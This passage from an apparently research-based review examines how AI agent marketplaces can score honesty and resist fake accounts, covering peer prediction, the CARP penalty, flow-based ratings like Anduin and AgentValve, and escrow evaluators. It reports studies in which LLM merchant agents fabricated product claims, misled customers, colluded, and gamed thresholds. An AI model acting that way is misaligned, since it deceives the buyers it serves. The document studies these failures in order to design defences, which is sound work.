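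This advantage depends on the task and possibly on the model. In a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with a reference separated good authors from bad ones more clearly in both sets of tasks, but it had also done better on those two with GPT-4o-mini. Robertson and Koyejo did not test authors who deliberately pad their texts with details that others are likely to mention. Such padding could raise their scores while making the texts less useful.

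Qiu and colleagues stayed closest to the original idea. They had several models answer the same question and used another model, called the expert, to estimate how likely each answer was. An honest, informative answer should help the expert predict the others, so a model's score is the change in the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gives another model's answer after seeing the first model's answer. If that probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is about 0.69, and if it halves, the score is about −0.69.

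In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues made a model with 8 billion parameters less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Using the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. The researchers think weak experts do well because they can't solve the questions themselves, so their predictions depend heavily on the answer they have just seen.

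The results were less consistent when they used the scores to evaluate models. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote both honest and deceptive answers, the honest ones scored higher on 80% of questions with an expert of half a billion parameters, but on only 44% with one of 3 billion. In another test, the best expert's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for the verdicts of the largest ordinary judge. The largest expert's scores had a correlation of −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. A platform would need some questions with known answers to find out which expert to use.

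Scores also track accuracy better in some subjects than in others. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across topics, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' expectations differ less in scientific subjects. Judging whether a seller was helpful or a post was worth reading is probably more like judging answers in the humanities than in mathematics.

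Their proof that honesty is rewarded also applies only when a single model deceives. They tested deception by several models at once using four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. Results were better with a smaller expert, though mixed when three copies were deceptive. On a platform where accounts are free, one owner could create enough deceptive accounts to form a majority.

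## Can a platform punish false claims it cannot check?

Marketplaces also depend on what sellers write about their goods. If a battery seller's agent adds "waterproof" to a listing, the platform can't know whether this is true without testing the battery. It can count complaints instead, but some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied ones do. In 2026, researchers designed a penalty called CARP that relies only on complaints. In their simulated markets, it reduced the sales of sellers that invented claims without reducing those of honest sellers. But it hardly changed what sellers wrote until the researchers added a short note to the sellers' prompts.

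### How often do AI merchants invent claims?

The researchers built their markets from the catalogues of 3,350 brands, with nearly 800,000 products, and had language models write the listings. A product's catalogue entry gives its materials, certifications, options and main features. Each listing began with only some of these, and the merchant could leave the gaps, fill them with other true attributes, or make something up. The fabrication rate is the share of merchant-added attributes that the catalogue entry did not support.

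Merchants competing with rivals invented 63–80% of the attributes they added, depending on the model, despite instructions to list only what the product really had. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewording the instruction as a polite request, a strict rule, an ethical appeal or a checklist did not reliably help. When merchants were warned that false claims lead to complaints and a penalty, the rate fell to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini, but was still 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama.

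The merchants' prompts contained conflicting instructions, which probably raised these rates. In one version, beating competitors was the merchant's "ONLY objective". In another, the merchant had to match every attribute its rivals listed and "ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could take to include the honesty instruction. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant sold something its rivals did not. Some of the unsupported claims may also have been true, since a catalogue can omit a real feature.

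False claims were less common in a market where agents were told neither to be honest nor to lie. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and about 65% of those contained a false factual claim. That is about 8% of all emails, though many emails made no factual claim.

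Some of these claims may have been mistakes. The agents rarely checked a fact before stating it, and checking did not seem to help. Of the claims that followed a relevant check, 44% were false, compared with 29% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for claim type and model. A penalty can make an agent with poor records more truthful only if it leads the agent to keep better ones.

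*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reduces this ambiguity by first confirming that the model knows what a customer is owed. Among eighteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, some rarely lied when they had only a business incentive to do so, while others lied in several kinds of customer service. Newer models can also mislead without stating a falsehood. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over groceries and rated how honestly each described its own price limits. When only one side knew both limits, the better-informed agents averaged 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The 63–80% range may therefore not apply to current models, particularly those trained to sell, but a platform can't assume that its merchants are honest.

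In the CARP experiments, AI buyers offered little protection against false claims. Given an honest listing and one for the same product with invented extra features, they chose the false listing at least 80% of the time. They had no way to check the features, so this shows only that they did not treat a longer list as a warning sign.

### Why a flat penalty hurts honest sellers

Suppose a seller's score r lies between 0 and 1. In each round, the score recovers a fraction ρ of its distance from 1, and the platform subtracts a penalty. The simplest penalty is c × D, where D is the share of buyers who complain and c sets the severity.

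If a fraction p of satisfied buyers complain anyway, an honest seller has D = p. Its score stops changing when the recovery equals the penalty:

ρ(1 − r) = c × p, so r = 1 − c × p/ρ.

With c = 1, p = 0.06 and ρ = 0.1, the score of a seller who has never lied settles at 0.4. If the platform reduced c to 0.1, that score would settle at 0.94, but liars would also lose only a tenth as many points for each complaint.

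### Forgiving some complaints

CARP replaces the flat penalty with

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The threshold τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives. If τ is 0.09, an honest seller with a complaint rate of 0.06 is not penalized, while a seller with a rate of 0.20 is penalized for the excess of 0.11. To set τ, the platform assumes that the sellers with the lowest complaint rates are nearly honest. It treats their rate as the background level of false complaints and adds a margin. For example, a background rate of 0.06 and a margin of 50% give a τ of 0.09.

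The factor 1 + λr raises the penalty for sellers with high scores. The researchers assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so its lies draw fewer complaints. They derive a λ of about 3.6, which makes the factor 1 for a seller with a score of 0 and 4.6 for one with a score of 1. This matches detection that is 4.6 times weaker for the most trusted sellers: if 60% of misled buyers complained about a seller with a score of 0, only 13% would complain about one with a score of 1. A flat penalty would therefore deter the seller with a score of 1 4.6 times less, even though its listings reach more buyers.

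### How did CARP compare with other penalties?

The researchers tested CARP in markets of thirty merchants over five rounds, with thirty markets for each model. Their measure of welfare falls when more buyers choose a product because of a false claim, and when honest sellers lose sales. The best possible score is zero, which a platform could reach if it knew the truth and removed every unsupported claim. For all four models, CARP achieved higher welfare than the other policies tested, and it closed most of the gap to zero.

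| Policy | How it uses complaints | Sales kept by honest sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Ignores them | 100% |
| Flat penalty with c = 3 | Subtracts the same amount for each one | 91% |
| Moving average | Gives recent ones more weight | 96% |
| Beta reputation | Averages good and bad outcomes over the seller's history | 96% |
| CUSUM | Acts once the running total of excess complaints passes a limit | 96% |
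| CARP without τ | Penalises all of them, more severely at high scores | 89% |
| CARP | Forgives those below τ | 100% |

Forgiving some complaints clearly protected honest sellers, since they kept only 89% of their sales without the threshold. The benefit of punishing trusted sellers more severely is less certain, because no other policy combined a flat penalty with a threshold. Five rounds may also be too few to show the full damage from a flat penalty. With the values of p and ρ used above, c = 3 would eventually reduce an honest seller's score to zero.

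All the merchants in this comparison also received the researchers' note when their scores fell, so the results describe CARP and the note together.

### A note to merchants whose scores fall

The note, called SPARC, appears in a merchant's prompt after a round in which the merchant's score fell. It says that whatever the merchant changed in its last listing is hurting it and should be reversed. It doesn't mention honesty or false claims. In a version with memory, a similar note stays in the prompt for the rest of the run. Without memory, merchants began to fabricate again once their scores recovered.

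To measure the note's effect, the researchers ran a separate experiment over six rounds with four groups:

- **Free lying:** the platform kept every score high, so merchants never saw the note.
- **Free lying with a placebo:** merchants received a message of the same length as SPARC, asking them to review the wording and organisation of their listings.
- **CARP with the placebo:** false claims could now lower a merchant's score, but the message was still the placebo.
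- **CARP with SPARC:** merchants received the real note when their scores fell.

The placebo messages appeared in the same rounds as SPARC did for the same merchant. They changed the fabrication rate by at most four percentage points, and adding the CARP penalty to the placebo made almost no further difference.

The real note greatly reduced fabrication. In the version with memory, the rate was 57 percentage points lower in one of the two open models than with free lying and the placebo, and 62 points lower in the other. It settled at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. The reductions were 17 points for GPT-4.1 mini and 34 points for Gemini, both of which fabricated less to begin with.

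The researchers conclude that the merchants became more honest out of self-interest and were not just following orders. But the note contains an order to "reverse that specific change this round", and if the change was a false claim, obeying the order removes it. The placebo contains no such order. A better test would show the real note to merchants whose scores had not fallen, but none of the four groups was set up this way.

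The merchants' explanations don't settle the question either. With the penalty and the note, 62–80% of them blamed the drop in their score on a claim they had added and decided to remove it, but the note had just told them that their last change was responsible. When the researchers instead explained in every prompt how false claims reduce sales, merchants often gave similar explanations, but fabrication stayed near 50%. A specific, well-timed order seems to work better than a general explanation of the incentives.

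Evidence from other simulations is mixed. *Institutional AI* (2026) found severe collusion between AI firms in 50.0% of runs without rules, 44.4% with a written rule, and 5.6% when an institution also issued warnings and fines. In *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), however, making proof of an offence certain did not change the behaviour of the agent most inclined to offend.

### What if the platform's estimates are wrong?

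CARP needs some nearly honest sellers to set τ. Suppose that even the best sellers invent a fifth of their claims, and that 60% of misled buyers and 6% of satisfied buyers complain. The lowest complaint rate is then about 17%, and a 50% margin raises τ to about 25%. A seller could invent more than a third of its claims without being penalized. But if many sellers have only a few customers, those with the lowest complaint rates may just have been lucky, which would make τ too strict for everyone else.

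The researchers did test less reliable complaints, but they recalculated τ from the true rate of false complaints each time, so the results show how CARP performs when the platform knows that rate. They left setting τ in a running market to future work.

*Analyzing the economic efficiency of eBay-like online reputation reporting mechanisms* (Dellarocas, 2001) models buyers who trust a seller only if its share of negative ratings stays below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, sellers can consistently exaggerate, and if it is too low, honest sellers have to understate their quality. The right threshold depends on how disappointed buyers must be before they leave a negative rating. In his model, an honest seller receives negative ratings on 16% of its sales if buyers tolerate a disappointment of one standard deviation, and on about 2% if they tolerate two. A platform that copied its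 threshold from another market could therefore be wrong by a factor of seven.

CARP also assumes the platform knows how much less carefully buyers check trusted sellers, which the researchers did not measure in a real market. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* makes a similar assumption by programming its simulated customers to check less when they trust an agent more. But in Dellarocas's model, buyers judge a purchase against their expectations, so a lie by a trusted seller disappoints them more and could lead to more complaints. If so, CARP would punish the best-rated sellers too severely.

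### Can sellers or their rivals exploit the threshold?

A seller can try to lie just little enough to keep its complaint rate at τ. If its claims reach every buyer, the share of claims it can invent without a penalty is

margin × p/(q − p),

where q is the chance that a misled buyer complains. With a margin of 0.5, p = 0.06 and q = 0.6, this is 5.6%.

In the researchers' main setting, a perfectly calculating liar using this strategy would mislead 2.3% of buyers. The figure rose to 8.8% when only 30% of misled buyers complained, and to 12.5% when 20% of satisfied buyers complained. CARP stopped working only when complaints about liars became almost as rare as the false complaints it allows for.

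The language models acting as merchants failed to lie this precisely. The researchers told them that the platform forgave a small share of complaints and that they should stay just below the limit, but not what the limit was. The merchants invented 47–77% of the claims they added, and their scores fell sharply. They still misled 24–35% of buyers under CARP, compared with 52–71% under CUSUM. A more capable model might come closer to the limit, and an owner could write a simple program that adds claims until the score drops and then removes the last one.

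Trusted sellers may be able to lie far more often. In the example where 13% of misled buyers complain about a seller with a perfect score, that seller could invent 43% of its claims without exceeding τ. The factor of 4.6 then has no effect, because it multiplies the excess over τ, which is zero.

Sellers could also alternate between lying and honesty. Dellarocas calculated how many unusually good sales a seller would need to restore its rating after a period of exaggeration. If the seller exaggerates by one standard deviation and later exceeds expectations by the same amount, it needs about 2.5 good sales for every deceptive one when buyers tolerate a disappointment of one standard deviation, and more than six when they tolerate two. Alternating is therefore less profitable when buyers rate leniently but judge sellers strictly by their few negative ratings. A seller that can reset its identity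 does not need to restore its rating.

The researchers did not test false complaints from rivals, and they list colluding merchants among the open problems. Suppose an honest seller has 1,000 sales per round and already receives 60 false complaints per round. With c = 1, ρ = 0.1, λ = 3.6 and τ = 0.09, a rival could eventually reduce the seller's score from 1 to 0.4 by adding about 55 complaints per round. If λ were zero, the rival would need to add about 90. A higher λ increases the penalty for lies by trusted sellers, but it also makes these sellers easier to attack. Peer prediction could reward honest complaints, but a rival may gain more from damaging the seller than it loses in payments.

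### Can the platform deliver the note?

The researchers controlled the merchants' prompts in the experiments, but on a real marketplace each merchant's owner controls them. A platform could send the note with each score update, and many agents would probably follow it, much as Moltbook's agents follow the site's checklist. But an owner could filter out the note, and a careful one might do so to guard against prompt injection. The researchers have not tried the design on a live market.

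Without the note, CARP can still protect buyers by reducing the sales of merchants with low scores. The placebo groups suggest that the merchants would change little, at least within six rounds. An owner who noticed the lost income could add a similar note, but would first have to work out which claim had caused the complaints.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Economists call this kind of problem a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, in which buyers see results but not what the seller did. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) analyses a seller that sells one item per period and decides after payment whether to make an effort. A sale goes badly with probability α if the seller makes the effort and with a higher probability β if it doesn't.

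Buyers cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so they have to punish both by offering less to sellers with negative ratings. If they forgave every bad result, cheating would cost nothing. Compared with a seller that could bind itself to honesty, even the best-performing seller in this system loses an average per period of

α/(β − α) × the cost of effort.

With α = 0.06 and β = 0.6, the loss is 11% of the cost of effort. Dellarocas shows that if buyers sometimes report wrongly, the same formula applies to the chances of a negative rating. If trust reduced the chance of a negative rating after cheating to 13%, the loss would rise to 85%.

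Publishing more of the seller's history does not reduce this loss. A system that shows only the latest rating can do as well as one that shows them all if buyers value good quality highly enough. In this example, with a discount factor of 0.9, they must value it at nearly four times the cost of effort. Dellarocas also found that platforms should treat missing ratings as positive. CARP effectively does this because it counts only complaints.

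Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, partly because it judges a seller on its complaint rate across many buyers, which averages out bad luck. Small sellers benefit less from this. An honest seller with 20 customers in a round and a 6% chance of a false complaint from each would exceed a 9% threshold about a third of the time.

CARP also lets sellers lie a little, so buyers bear part of the loss. The share of claims a seller can safely invent depends on the same ratio as the loss formula, the rate of false complaints divided by the difference between the two complaint rates. A platform can reduce both losses by making complaints more accurate, but changing the margin only shifts the loss between buyers and honest sellers.

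Complaints become more accurate if buyers can have a claim checked after they pay. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tested a market in which sellers could back a claim with a deposit. If the claim proved false, the buyer received the deposit minus a fee for the check. Sales of misdescribed goods fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and total sales rose by 29%. But when the researchers told sellers they faced a price war, deposits made little difference to the number of misdescribed goods. Neither deposits nor complaints would do much about claims that are hard to check even after purchase, such as where the cobalt in a battery was mined.

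## Can a score be built that fake accounts cannot inflate?

Someone with many accounts can outvote honest raters, file false complaints against a rival, or write a seller's entire feedback record. Because such accounts are hard to detect, some researchers have looked for scores that stay reliable when nobody knows which accounts are fake. No score that treats all accounts alike can stay reliable in this situation. A score is much more reliable if each buyer calculates it from its own past purchases, but it then gives little help to buyers and sellers with no history.

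### Why copying defeats a score that treats everyone alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved the negative result in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. They represent a community as a network in which accounts are points and expressions of trust, such as ratings or payments, are links. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the accounts changes nobody's score. Average star ratings and karma are symmetric, as is PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them.

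Suppose an attacker's shop has a low score, and a rival shop called Best has the highest score in the market. The attacker can catch up in four steps:

1. He opens one new account for every account in the market, including Best.
2. He links the new accounts to one another in the same pattern as the originals. If a customer gave Best five stars, the copy of that customer gives the copy of Best five stars.
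3. The market now has two identical halves with no links between them, so swapping every account with its copy would leave the pattern unchanged.
4. Since the score depends only on the pattern, Best and its copy must have the same score.

The attacker now owns an account that ties for first place, although no honest participant has ever dealt with it. If he makes nine copies of the market, a buyer that chooses at random among the top-scoring shops will pick one of the attacker's shops 90% of the time. A symmetric scoring rule can resist this attack only if it gives every account in a market the same score, which makes it useless to buyers.

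In practice, an attacker would rarely have to copy everything. To match a shop's average rating, he only needs to copy that shop's ratings, which costs well under a cent per rating in the ERC-8004 registry on Base.

*Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) presents a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric score can fully protect its ranking even from attackers who add only one account. PageRank, for example, scores each page by the share of time a web surfer would spend there if he followed links at random and sometimes jumped to a random page. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) describes a page that links only to a partner page, which links only back to it. If the surfer has a 15% chance of jumping at each step, he returns to the first page with probability 0.85², or about 0.72. Each arrival then leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.72),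 or about 3.6 visits. A page the surfer would otherwise rarely return to can therefore more than triple its score by adding one such partner.

The theorem sets a very strict standard. As Hopcroft and Sheldon point out, a score fails if any account can ever improve its rank by adding fake ones, so a score that fails might still limit how much an account gains this way. The theorem also applies only to a network at a single moment. Copies are newer than the originals, so a platform could give more weight to old accounts, but an attacker could wait for the copies to age.

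### Starting from trusted accounts

The copying argument fails if the score starts from one particular account. Suppose a buyer scores shops by how closely they are connected to its own account. The attacker can copy the buyer along with everyone else, but the real buyer's account has no links to the copied half of the market.

A platform can also choose a few starting accounts on behalf of all its users. EigenTrust, which its designers published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, does this with a set of pre-trusted accounts. Each account i divides its trust among the accounts it has dealt with, and c(i, j) is the share that it gives to account j. The score of account j is

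t(j) = a × p(j) + (1 − a) × [c(1, j) × t(1) + c(2, j) × t(2) + …].

Here p(j) is the share of starting trust that the platform gives to account j. This share is zero unless j is pre-trusted. The parameter a determines how much of the total score comes directly from starting trust. PageRank uses a similar formula but gives every page the same p(j), so an attacker who creates as many new pages as already exist receives half of the starting trust.

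Under EigenTrust, a new account starts with no trust. Fake accounts can pass trust among themselves, but they lose a fraction a of it at each step. If honest accounts give them a total of x, the fake accounts together can hold at most x(1 − a)/a, however many there are. With a = 0.15, that limit is about 5.7x, and it is zero if no honest account trusts any of them.

This protection depends on choosing the right accounts to trust. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) notes that EigenTrust isn't fully distributed because it needs pre-trusted accounts. An attacker who gained control of one could give starting trust directly to their own accounts, and every user would see the inflated scores.

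### Maximum flow

A buyer choosing among shops it has never used can start from its past purchases. If it has paid shop A $10 and shop B $5, for example, it could look at where the other customers of A and B have shopped.

An attacker can open ten accounts that each pay A $0.01 and pay the attacker's own shop $100. If the buyer counts the customers the shop shares with A, the shop has ten endorsements. If the buyer adds up what those customers spent at the shop, it has $1,000 in its favour, all of which the attacker paid to himself.

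Maximum flow avoids both problems by treating payments as pipes. The buyer's pipe to A can carry $10, and its pipe to B can carry $5. Pipes also lead from A to each of its other customers, and from each of those customers to the other shops it has paid. Each pipe can carry as much as the customer at one end paid the shop at the other. A shop's score is the largest amount that could flow to it from the buyer.

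A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe. Each of the ten routes through the attacker's accounts has a $0.01 pipe just after A, so together they carry at most $0.10, even though the pipes beyond that point can carry $100 each.

Now suppose a real customer has paid $4 to A and $3 to shop C, which gives C a score of $3. To beat C, the attacker would have to pay more than $3 to A or B, and those shops would keep the money. Splitting the payment among more accounts wouldn't change the total. No shop can score more than $15, because the buyer's own two pipes can't carry more.

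Both limits hold because the flow from the buyer to a shop cannot exceed the total capacity of any cut, which is a set of pipes that separates the two. The pipes from A to the fake accounts form a cut of $0.10, and the buyer's own pipes form a cut of $15.

Loiseau notes that flow protects an account's score but not its rank. An account on the path to a higher-ranked rival can stop passing trust on, which may lower the rival's score. PathRank prevents this by ranking accounts according to their shortest path from the observer. The shortest path to a higher-ranked account never passes through a lower-ranked one, so the lower-ranked account cannot hurt its rival by withholding trust.

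Stannat and colleagues identify the other weakness, which is that several fake accounts can each use the same trust. In the example, the attacker could open 100 shops and have his ten accounts pay each of them. Every shop would then score $0.10, and a buyer that risked $0.10 with each could lose $10.

### Anduin: rating sellers by past payments

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used flow to rate sellers that AI agents pay through x402. They work or have worked at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used in most of these payments. Their data cover 66 million payments, totalling $6.1 million, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent.

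Bazaar, an earlier system from 2011, used maximum flow to decide whether a single purchase was too risky. Anduin uses maximum flow to rank sellers that the buyer has not tried. Several sellers can reach the limit on plain flow and tie, which is a problem for ranking. This happened for 78% of the buyers in the study's test, so Ramji and colleagues also designed two looser ratings.

Suppose a buyer has paid shop A $4. Another customer has paid $8 to A and $8 to a new shop, C, and a third has paid each shop $1.

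- **Plain flow.** The two other customers share the buyer's $4 pipe, so C scores $4.
- **Summed flow.** Each customer gets its own copy of the $4 pipe. One carries $4 and the other $1, so C scores $5.
- **Amplified flow.** The two copies form a single $8 pipe that either customer can use, so C scores $8.

Under all three ratings, an attacker's shop can score no more than the attacker has paid to shops the buyer already uses. Every path from the buyer to the attacker's shop goes through the pipes from those shops to the attacker's accounts, and neither looser rating increases their capacity. Only plain flow also limits a seller's score to the amount the buyer has spent in the past.

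Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on payments from the 90 days before 21 June. For each buyer, they ranked the sellers that buyer had not tried, an average of 381, then checked which new seller the buyer paid first in the next 30 days. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to get a new shop to the top of every buyer's list, or into the top ten.

| Rating | Buyers whose next seller came first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost of a top-ten place on every list |
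|---|---|---|---|
| Usage ranking (number of payments) | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Shared customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering (number of shared customers) | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The flow ratings in the table count the dollar value of each payment plus its transaction fee. Amplified flow did slightly better, at 23.6%, when it used the logarithm of the amount paid, which reduces the influence of large payments. This is far above the 3.7% for usage ranking, but it exceeds the 23.2% for collaborative filtering by only about three of the 813 buyers tested.

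Anduin's advantage is that it costs more to manipulate. Reaching first place under amplified flow costs $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% under collaborative filtering. First place in the usage ranking costs even more, because the attacker would have to make about 12.8 million payments to his own shop and pay a fee on each. However, a top-ten place in the usage ranking costs less than under any of the flow ratings.

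An attacker can reach the most valuable buyers more cheaply than the 20% figure suggests. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place on its list would cost about $290 under any of Anduin's ratings, so an attacker who diverted slightly more than 2.3% of that buyer's spending would make a profit. A top-ten place on every list costs about $1.40 per buyer under amplified flow, and might be enough with agents that contact several sellers and take the first offer. The attacker's real loss may be smaller if he has a use for the services he buys from established shops.

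The test covers only a small and unusually active group. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, 3,656 made another payment the following month, and 813 of those paid a seller that was new to them and already had at least two buyers.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the attacker controls none of the shops a buyer has already paid. When a typical purchase costs one cent, an attacker could open a cheap, useful service and wait for customers. Suppose he owned shop A in the first example, which the buyer had paid $10. Ten fake accounts could each pay $10 to A and $10 to his second shop, and he would get back everything except fees. Plain flow would still limit the second shop's score to $10, but summed and amplified flow would give it $100, and more accounts would raise it further. Anduin's two more accurate ratings can therefore lose their protection after a single purchase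 from the attacker.

The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the shop the attacker is promoting, because such a payment would reflect genuine service. A shop that serves its first customers well and then starts to cheat can have a high score without any fake accounts.

### AgentValve: limiting what buyers can lose

Anduin recommends sellers but does not limit what a buyer then spends with them. AgentValve, designed by Zhang and colleagues, decides whether each payment can go ahead. Each account in its network trusts certain others up to a fixed amount, called the capacity of the link between them. A payment works as follows:

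1. The buyer finds one or more chains of trust that lead from its account to the seller. Software outside the blockchain does the search, because searching a whole network on a blockchain would be expensive.
2. A program on the blockchain checks that the chains have enough unused capacity for the payment. It then transfers the money and reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it.
3. The buyer reviews the purchase. A positive review releases the capacity and creates new trust from the buyer to the seller, equal to the payment. A neutral review only releases the capacity, and a negative one destroys it. If the buyer leaves no review before a deadline, the program treats the review as neutral.

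Suppose only two links lead from honest accounts to an attacker's accounts, each with a capacity of $10. Every payment from an honest buyer to the attacker must use one of these links, so honest buyers can never have more than $20 at risk at once. The attacker cannot raise this limit by adding thousands of accounts or any amount of trust among them. Since each payment reserves capacity, a hundred fake shops would have to share the same $20, which removes the weakness that Stannat and colleagues identified.

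The first trust comes from accounts called TrustRoots, which the designers assume are honest. A new seller can buy trust from a TrustRoot by paying a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount of trust. A fraudster who pays $20 can therefore put at most $20 of buyers' money at risk at any one time, unless good reviews from honest buyers raise that limit. A hobbyist could start with a dollar, whereas a flat entry fee would charge a hobbyist as much as a large business.

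The limit covers the money at risk at one moment, not the total that buyers can lose over time. A seller that earns positive reviews on 100 payments of $10 gains $1,000 of trust, which it could later exploit all at once. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, their payments count as neutral, and the seller regains that capacity and can repeat the fraud.

Dishonest buyers can also cause damage by sending payments along chains of honest accounts and then leaving negative reviews, which destroy trust between those accounts. They first need trust from their own accounts to honest ones, which they can get only by paying honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues prove that if chains can have at most H links, each dollar paid to honest sellers can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest accounts, or $9 with a limit of ten links. The damage reached this maximum in an artificial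 network built for the attack. In a network based on real Ethereum transactions, the average never exceeded about $3.60 per dollar, even with a limit of 16 links.

An attacker can also tie up trust without destroying it by repeatedly making a payment and withholding the review until the deadline. The designers suggest ways to reduce this problem but have not solved it.

In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the money at risk stayed within the limit, as the proof guarantees. The tests of honest payments are more informative, because a system that blocked every payment would also stay within the limit. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of up to about $12 on a network based on Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links. Each payment was between two randomly chosen accounts connected by some chain of trust. Even with chains of up to ten links, only half the payments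 went through. Of the 50 that failed, 44 exceeded the network's capacity, and the limits on the number and length of chains blocked the other six.

In a denser artificial network of 8,192 accounts, all 100 payments went through. Real buyers might also succeed more often than random pairs, since 87% of the transfers used to build the Ethereum network were repeat payments between the same two parties. After one good review, a buyer can pay the same seller directly, up to the amount it paid before.

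Even the simplest payment would cost between $0.04 and $0.21 in Ethereum fees, about three times the fee for an ordinary transfer. That may be acceptable for a $20 purchase, but the median x402 payment is one cent. A cheaper blockchain would reduce the cost.

### The cost to newcomers

On its first day, an honest newcomer looks just like a fake account, so a score can't help one without also helping the other. Friedman and Resnick similarly showed that when anyone can freely take a new name, established players have to treat all newcomers worse. Flow-based ratings do this automatically, because an account with no links to established ones gets no flow.

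Anduin cannot rate any sellers for a buyer that has made no purchases. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers could start from a list of approved sellers, but somebody would have to choose the list. After one purchase, Anduin can produce some ratings, but only from the other customers of the seller the buyer paid. Even among the 813 active buyers, about 9% next paid a seller that Anduin could not rate for them.

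A new seller remains unrated for a buyer until it is paid by someone who has bought from one of the same sellers as that buyer. It could speed this up as an attacker would, by opening accounts that pay both established sellers and itself. Under amplified flow, a place in the top 25 on all 813 lists would cost $554. Raising the cost of manipulation therefore also raises the cost for an honest newcomer to get noticed quickly, and the money goes to established sellers.

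A platform could reserve some places on each list for unrated sellers. But if an attacker opened 99 new shops for every honest one, a random draw for those places would give the attacker 99% of them. To prevent this, the platform would need to limit new accounts, such as by charging a fee or requiring proof of identity.

Established sellers also benefit from payments that may be weak evidence of quality. In Ramji and colleagues' data, 51% of buyer–seller pairs had only one payment between them. A customer that felt cheated and never returned leaves the same record as one that was satisfied but needed the service only once. With a 90-day window, a seller that switches to a cheaper, weaker model keeps benefiting from its old payments for up to three months.

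Counting the days on which a customer paid a seller could improve the score, since repeat custom is a better sign of satisfaction. This raised the accuracy of amplified flow to 25.5%. It would force attackers to wait as well as pay, although Ramji and colleagues could not estimate what the delay would cost them. AgentValve uses buyers' reviews, which are a more direct sign of quality if buyers can judge the service before the deadline.

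Anduin's accuracy figures measure how well a rating predicts which sellers buyers will choose next, but buyers may choose sellers because they are popular or easy to find. To learn whether the ratings identify good sellers, researchers would have to compare the service buyers receive with and without the ratings.

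## What can escrow, outside checks and verified identity add?

A buyer that doesn't trust a seller's score can hold back payment until someone has checked the work, or deal only with agents whose owners would have to answer for fraud. Either way, the score matters less, but the buyer has to trust whoever checks the work or vouches for the owner.

### Escrow with an evaluator

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for such payments on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It is still a draft. Each job has a client that pays, a provider that does the work, and an evaluator that decides whether the work is acceptable:

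1. The client creates the job, names the evaluator, sets a deadline and agrees a price with the provider.
2. The client pays the money into a program on the blockchain. It can't withdraw the money by itself before the deadline.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work.
4. The evaluator either approves the work, which releases the payment to the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client gets a refund.

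Nobody can appeal the evaluator's decision, so a provider can steal the payment by bribing the evaluator or by being the evaluator itself. In the *ERC-8183* discussion on the forum Ethereum Magicians, one developer pointed out that if the same person controls the provider and evaluator accounts, the provider can deliver nothing and still be paid, and the record will show a normal completed job. The proposal recommends turning completed jobs into positive feedback on ERC-8004, so the theft could improve the provider's reputation.

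The client can cheat too. The proposal lets the client act as its own evaluator, so it can reject good work and take back the money. If a third party evaluates the work, the client can bribe them to reject it, or just to stay silent until the deadline.

Honest evaluators also have a reason to be lenient, because the proposal's sample code pays their fee only when they approve. Another participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion argued for charging the fee on rejections too. In their example, the evaluator receives two cents on a $5 job and pays one to five cents in transaction fees, which leaves almost nothing for reading the work.

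One developer has built a version, so far on a test network, that picks evaluators at random from accounts that have put down a stake. This makes collusion harder but doesn't end it. If the chance of selection is proportional to stake, an owner with a tenth of the total stake would evaluate about a tenth of its own jobs. It could submit worthless work on every job and collect payment for the ones it evaluates.

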